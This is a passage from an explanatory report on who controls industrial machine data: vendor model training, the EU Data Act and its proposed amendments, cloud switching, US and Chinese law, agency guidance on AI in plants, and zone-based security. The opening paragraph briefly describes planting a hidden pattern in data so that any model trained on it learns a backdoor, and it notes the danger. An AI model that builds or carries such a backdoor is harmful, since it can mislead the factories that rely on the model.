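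Training a model on the plant's data without permission is the hardest misuse to prove because the readings never leave the vendor. The plant could try membership inference, which estimates whether particular data was used to train a model, but the vendor can dispute a probability. The plant could instead hide an artificial pattern in its data that any model trained on it would learn to recognise. This is a backdoor, and it would be dangerous in a model that other factories rely on.

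No test can prove that a vendor has deleted a plant's data. A storage audit can prove that the vendor has the data, because only someone who has it can respond correctly, but a vendor that kept a copy can fail the audit on purpose. A written confirmation of deletion is still useful, because the plant can sue over a specific false statement if the readings reappear. The contract should specify whether the vendor must also delete models trained on the readings, because the standard Catena-X clause mentions only the data and its copies.

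### The EU Data Act

In the European Union, the Data Act gives plants rights beyond those in their contracts. Since September 12, 2025, it has applied to connected products, which include most machines that record readings and can transmit them. The rights belong to the user, meaning the company that owns, rents or leases the machine. The company that controls the readings, usually the machine builder, is the data holder.

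The plant can demand the readings the builder has readily available, free of charge, in the same quality as the builder has and, where technically feasible, continuously. It can also have the builder send them to another company, such as a competing maintenance firm, and the builder may ask that company for reasonable compensation. The plant can't use this right to have readings sent to companies the EU has designated as gatekeepers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

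The right covers raw and lightly processed data and the information needed to interpret them, but not conclusions that the builder drew with its own substantial investment. The plant can therefore demand the vibration readings from its press but probably not the builder's diagnosis. Most builders with fewer than 50 employees are exempt.

The Act also allows the builder to use the plant's non-personal data only under a contract with the plant. The builder must not use the data to work out the plant's economic situation or production methods in a way that could harm the plant's market position. A builder that used a press's running hours to set the price of a spare part would probably break this rule, but the plant would have to show how the builder set the price.

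A company that receives data at the plant's request must use them only for the agreed purpose, delete them when it no longer needs them, and not use them to develop a competing machine. If it breaks these rules, it may have to erase the data, compensate those it harmed and, in serious cases, stop selling what it made with the data. The law covers much of what the Catena-X rule is meant to achieve, but it has the same problem of proving a breach.

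Trade secrets don't automatically block a request for data. According to HLC's *EU Digital Omnibus and Data Act*, the builder, as data holder, and the plant first agree on protective measures, such as confidentiality terms. If they can't agree, or the plant breaks the terms, the builder may withhold the secret data. It may refuse a request outright only in exceptional circumstances. It then has to show, case by case, that serious economic damage would result despite all possible measures, according to a note from the Council of the EU.

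### Changing the cloud provider

The Data Act also lets customers switch cloud providers. The notice period may not exceed two months, and the old provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move. From January 12, 2027, providers may not charge for switching.

Thirty days is a short time to move a plant's raw vibration data. A 100 Mbit/s line can move 32 TB in that time, about 14 years of readings from one example sensor. A plant with 100 such sensors and a year of records has 227 TB and would need a 700 Mbit/s line to finish in time. The customer may extend the period once, and a plant this size should plan to do so.

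A plant that changes vendors can take its own data and the results it obtained from the service, but not the vendor's trade secrets. It will get its old diagnoses but seldom the model that produced them, so the new vendor may have to start without a model adjusted to the plant's machines.

### The amendments as of December 2026

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the Data Act as part of its Digital Omnibus package, but none of them is law yet.

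In the most disputed proposal, the Commission wants to let data holders refuse a request if there is a high risk that trade secrets would reach companies based in, or controlled from, countries with weaker protection than the EU's. A machine builder could then refuse to send readings to a maintenance firm because of who owns the firm. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) reports that the Council's compromise text of June 22 kept this ground for refusal and added official guidance on how to use it.

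By contrast, a draft opinion for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee (2026) aims to keep refusal a last resort, after technical, organisational and contractual safeguards. According to Simmons & Simmons, it would delete the new ground for refusal. The internal market committee's draft would also stop builders from relying on "generalised assumptions" about a country or an owner, and would have authorities review refusals quickly. The two committees in charge of the file left the matter out of their joint draft.

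The other dispute affects plants with older cloud contracts. The Commission would exempt two kinds of service from most switching rules if the contract dates from September 12, 2025 or earlier: services that the provider has largely adapted to one customer, and services from smaller providers. A diagnosis platform could easily fit both descriptions. The Council's June text would also allow proportionate penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. Both committees want to delete the exemptions, partly because providers could relabel standard services as custom-made.

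The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that Parliament was due to settle its own position in February. That date now looks doubtful. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported on December 7 that Parliament's talks had paused because of a dispute within its largest group. Until the two institutions agree, the 2023 text applies in full, and a builder has no legal basis for refusing a request on the proposed new ground.

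### The United States and China

The United States has no general federal law that entitles a factory to the readings from its own machines. Contracts determine who gets the data, and the party that writes the contract usually keeps it. Some states have right-to-repair laws, such as Colorado's for farm equipment, but these cover tools, parts and manuals more than streams of readings.

A plant can sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 if someone misuses its secrets, provided it took reasonable measures to protect them. Uploading a furnace's temperature curves without confidentiality terms could weaken the claim. In the US, a deletion order can also cover models trained on the data. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission made the photo-app company Everalbum delete models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. That case concerned consumers, and a factory would have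 to secure the same remedy in its contract.

China's Data Security Law of 2021 sorts data by their importance to the country, and a company needs to pass a government assessment before it sends "important data" abroad. Rules from 2024 eased this by letting companies assume their data are not important unless the authorities have said otherwise. Vibration data from an ordinary pump are unlikely to count as important, but readings from a power grid might, which would keep a foreign machine builder from monitoring the equipment from its own country. The government also plans to set up more than 100 "trusted data spaces" by 2028, so the approach behind Catena-X is spreading beyond Europe.

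### What security agencies advise

On December 3, 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC published joint guidance on AI in OT from nine agencies in seven countries, including the German, British and Canadian cybersecurity authorities. The guidance is addressed to operators of critical infrastructure and is voluntary.

Much of the agencies' guidance concerns what vendors can do with a plant's data. They advise operators to find out where training data are stored, keep the data under their own control, and learn how the vendor accesses them, especially remotely or from abroad. They warn that a foreign vendor may have to obey its own government against the customer's interests.

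Two kinds of plant data need protection. Engineering data, such as network diagrams and equipment lists, stay valuable to attackers for years. Process readings, such as pressures, temperatures and flow rates, are short-lived, but a model trained on them can preserve their statistical patterns for much longer, even if the vendor deletes the readings after 30 days.

The agencies want the contract to settle such matters. It should state:

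- whether the vendor may train on operational data, where the data are stored, how they travel and how the vendor encrypts them
- which AI functions the product contains, what software they consist of and where the models run
- that the vendor will report signs that its AI can give improper advice
- when the operator can switch AI functions off
- who handles security incidents in the cloud, and what the operator may audit

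The guidance prefers pushing data out to giving outsiders standing access. The example sensor's edge device would therefore open the connection to the cloud, and the firewall would refuse every connection from outside. Traffic could still flow both ways, because an MQTT client that subscribes to a topic receives messages over the connection it opened. A compromised broker could use that connection to send it something harmful. The agencies therefore recommend one-way transfer where data pass into business networks, with a staging area that the plant can audit. If the edge device needs a new model, it can fetch one on its own schedule.

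The agencies advise operators to add the AI system's failure states to their safety procedures, including how to bypass or replace it, and to set the performance level at which the plant returns to conventional methods. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. In their example of a maintenance system, the AI can only read data, and the operator logs every input and output with its time. That log would also help a plant reconstruct which readings a vendor received.

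### Zero trust and zones

A US guide from April 2026 applies zero trust to OT, which means that a computer gets no privileges merely because it is on the internal network. Every user and device must prove its identity for each connection and gets access only to what its task requires. The private network through which attackers entered the Polish heat and power plant followed the opposite principle.

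Office access controls do not transfer easily to a plant. Many controllers cannot check identities, so a gateway in front of them has to do it. A strict check can also lock an operator out during an emergency, so the plant needs a local way to stop a machine without a login server. For remote maintenance, zero trust could mean that the machine builder's technician gets access to one press for two hours after someone at the plant approves it.

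IEC 62443, an international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, describes how to divide a plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs. Engineers route all traffic between zones through defined channels, called conduits, which they can monitor and restrict. They then give each zone a target security level from 1, which protects against accidental misuse, to 4, which protects against well-funded specialists.

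In the example, the press controller and its safety switch would be in one zone with a high security level, the vibration sensor and edge device in another, and the vendor's cloud outside both. The sensor zone needs a conduit to the cloud, but the cloud needs no conduit for writing to the controller. An intruder who took over the diagnosis service could then falsify diagnoses but not move the press. Zones limit the damage from an attack on the vendor, but they don't control what the vendor does with readings it is entitled to receive.

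### Which rules are binding, and do they work?

| Rule or advice | Is it binding? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Data Act | Yes, since September 12, 2025 | National authorities and courts |
| Digital Omnibus changes to the Data Act | No, still a proposal | Nobody yet |
| Catena-X agreement | Yes, for the companies that conclude it | The parties, in court |
| The Commission's model contract terms | Only if the parties adopt them | The parties, in court |
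| Joint guidance of December 2025 | No | Nobody |
| Zero trust guide of April 2026 | Not for private plants in general | Nobody |
| IEC 62443 | Only where a contract or law requires it | The customer or authority that requires it |

Advice can also become binding through regulation or contracts. The EU's NIS2 directive requires utilities and many manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks from their suppliers, and following IEC 62443 is one way to show that they do. Bird & Bird notes that the Commission published model terms for data access and standard clauses for cloud contracts on the day it proposed the Omnibus. A plant can copy these into its next contract.

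There is little evidence on whether any of this changes what companies do. Germany's implementing law took effect only on May 30, 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons, and gave the Federal Network Agency the power to investigate complaints. The announcement of *One year of the Data Act* (2026), an event held by FIGIEFA, the European association of car-parts distributors, describes a study by the company CARUSO of how more than 25 vehicle makers apply the Act, but gives no results. Access to car data may also be a poor guide to access in factories.

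Catena-X requires members to prove that their software conforms to its standards. This shows that connectors can conclude agreements correctly, but not that recipients keep them. The joint guidance uses a fictional generator as its example and doesn't report whether plants that follow it have fewer incidents. IEC 62443 certification likewise covers how a product or plant is built, not how often it is attacked. Comparing attacks on certified and uncertified plants would be difficult because few victims publish enough detail.

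A European plant can test how its own machine builder handles data requests by asking for one day of raw readings from one machine, timing the response, and comparing the file with the edge device's signed copy. If the builder refuses, it must give written reasons and notify the authority, and the plant can lodge a complaint.
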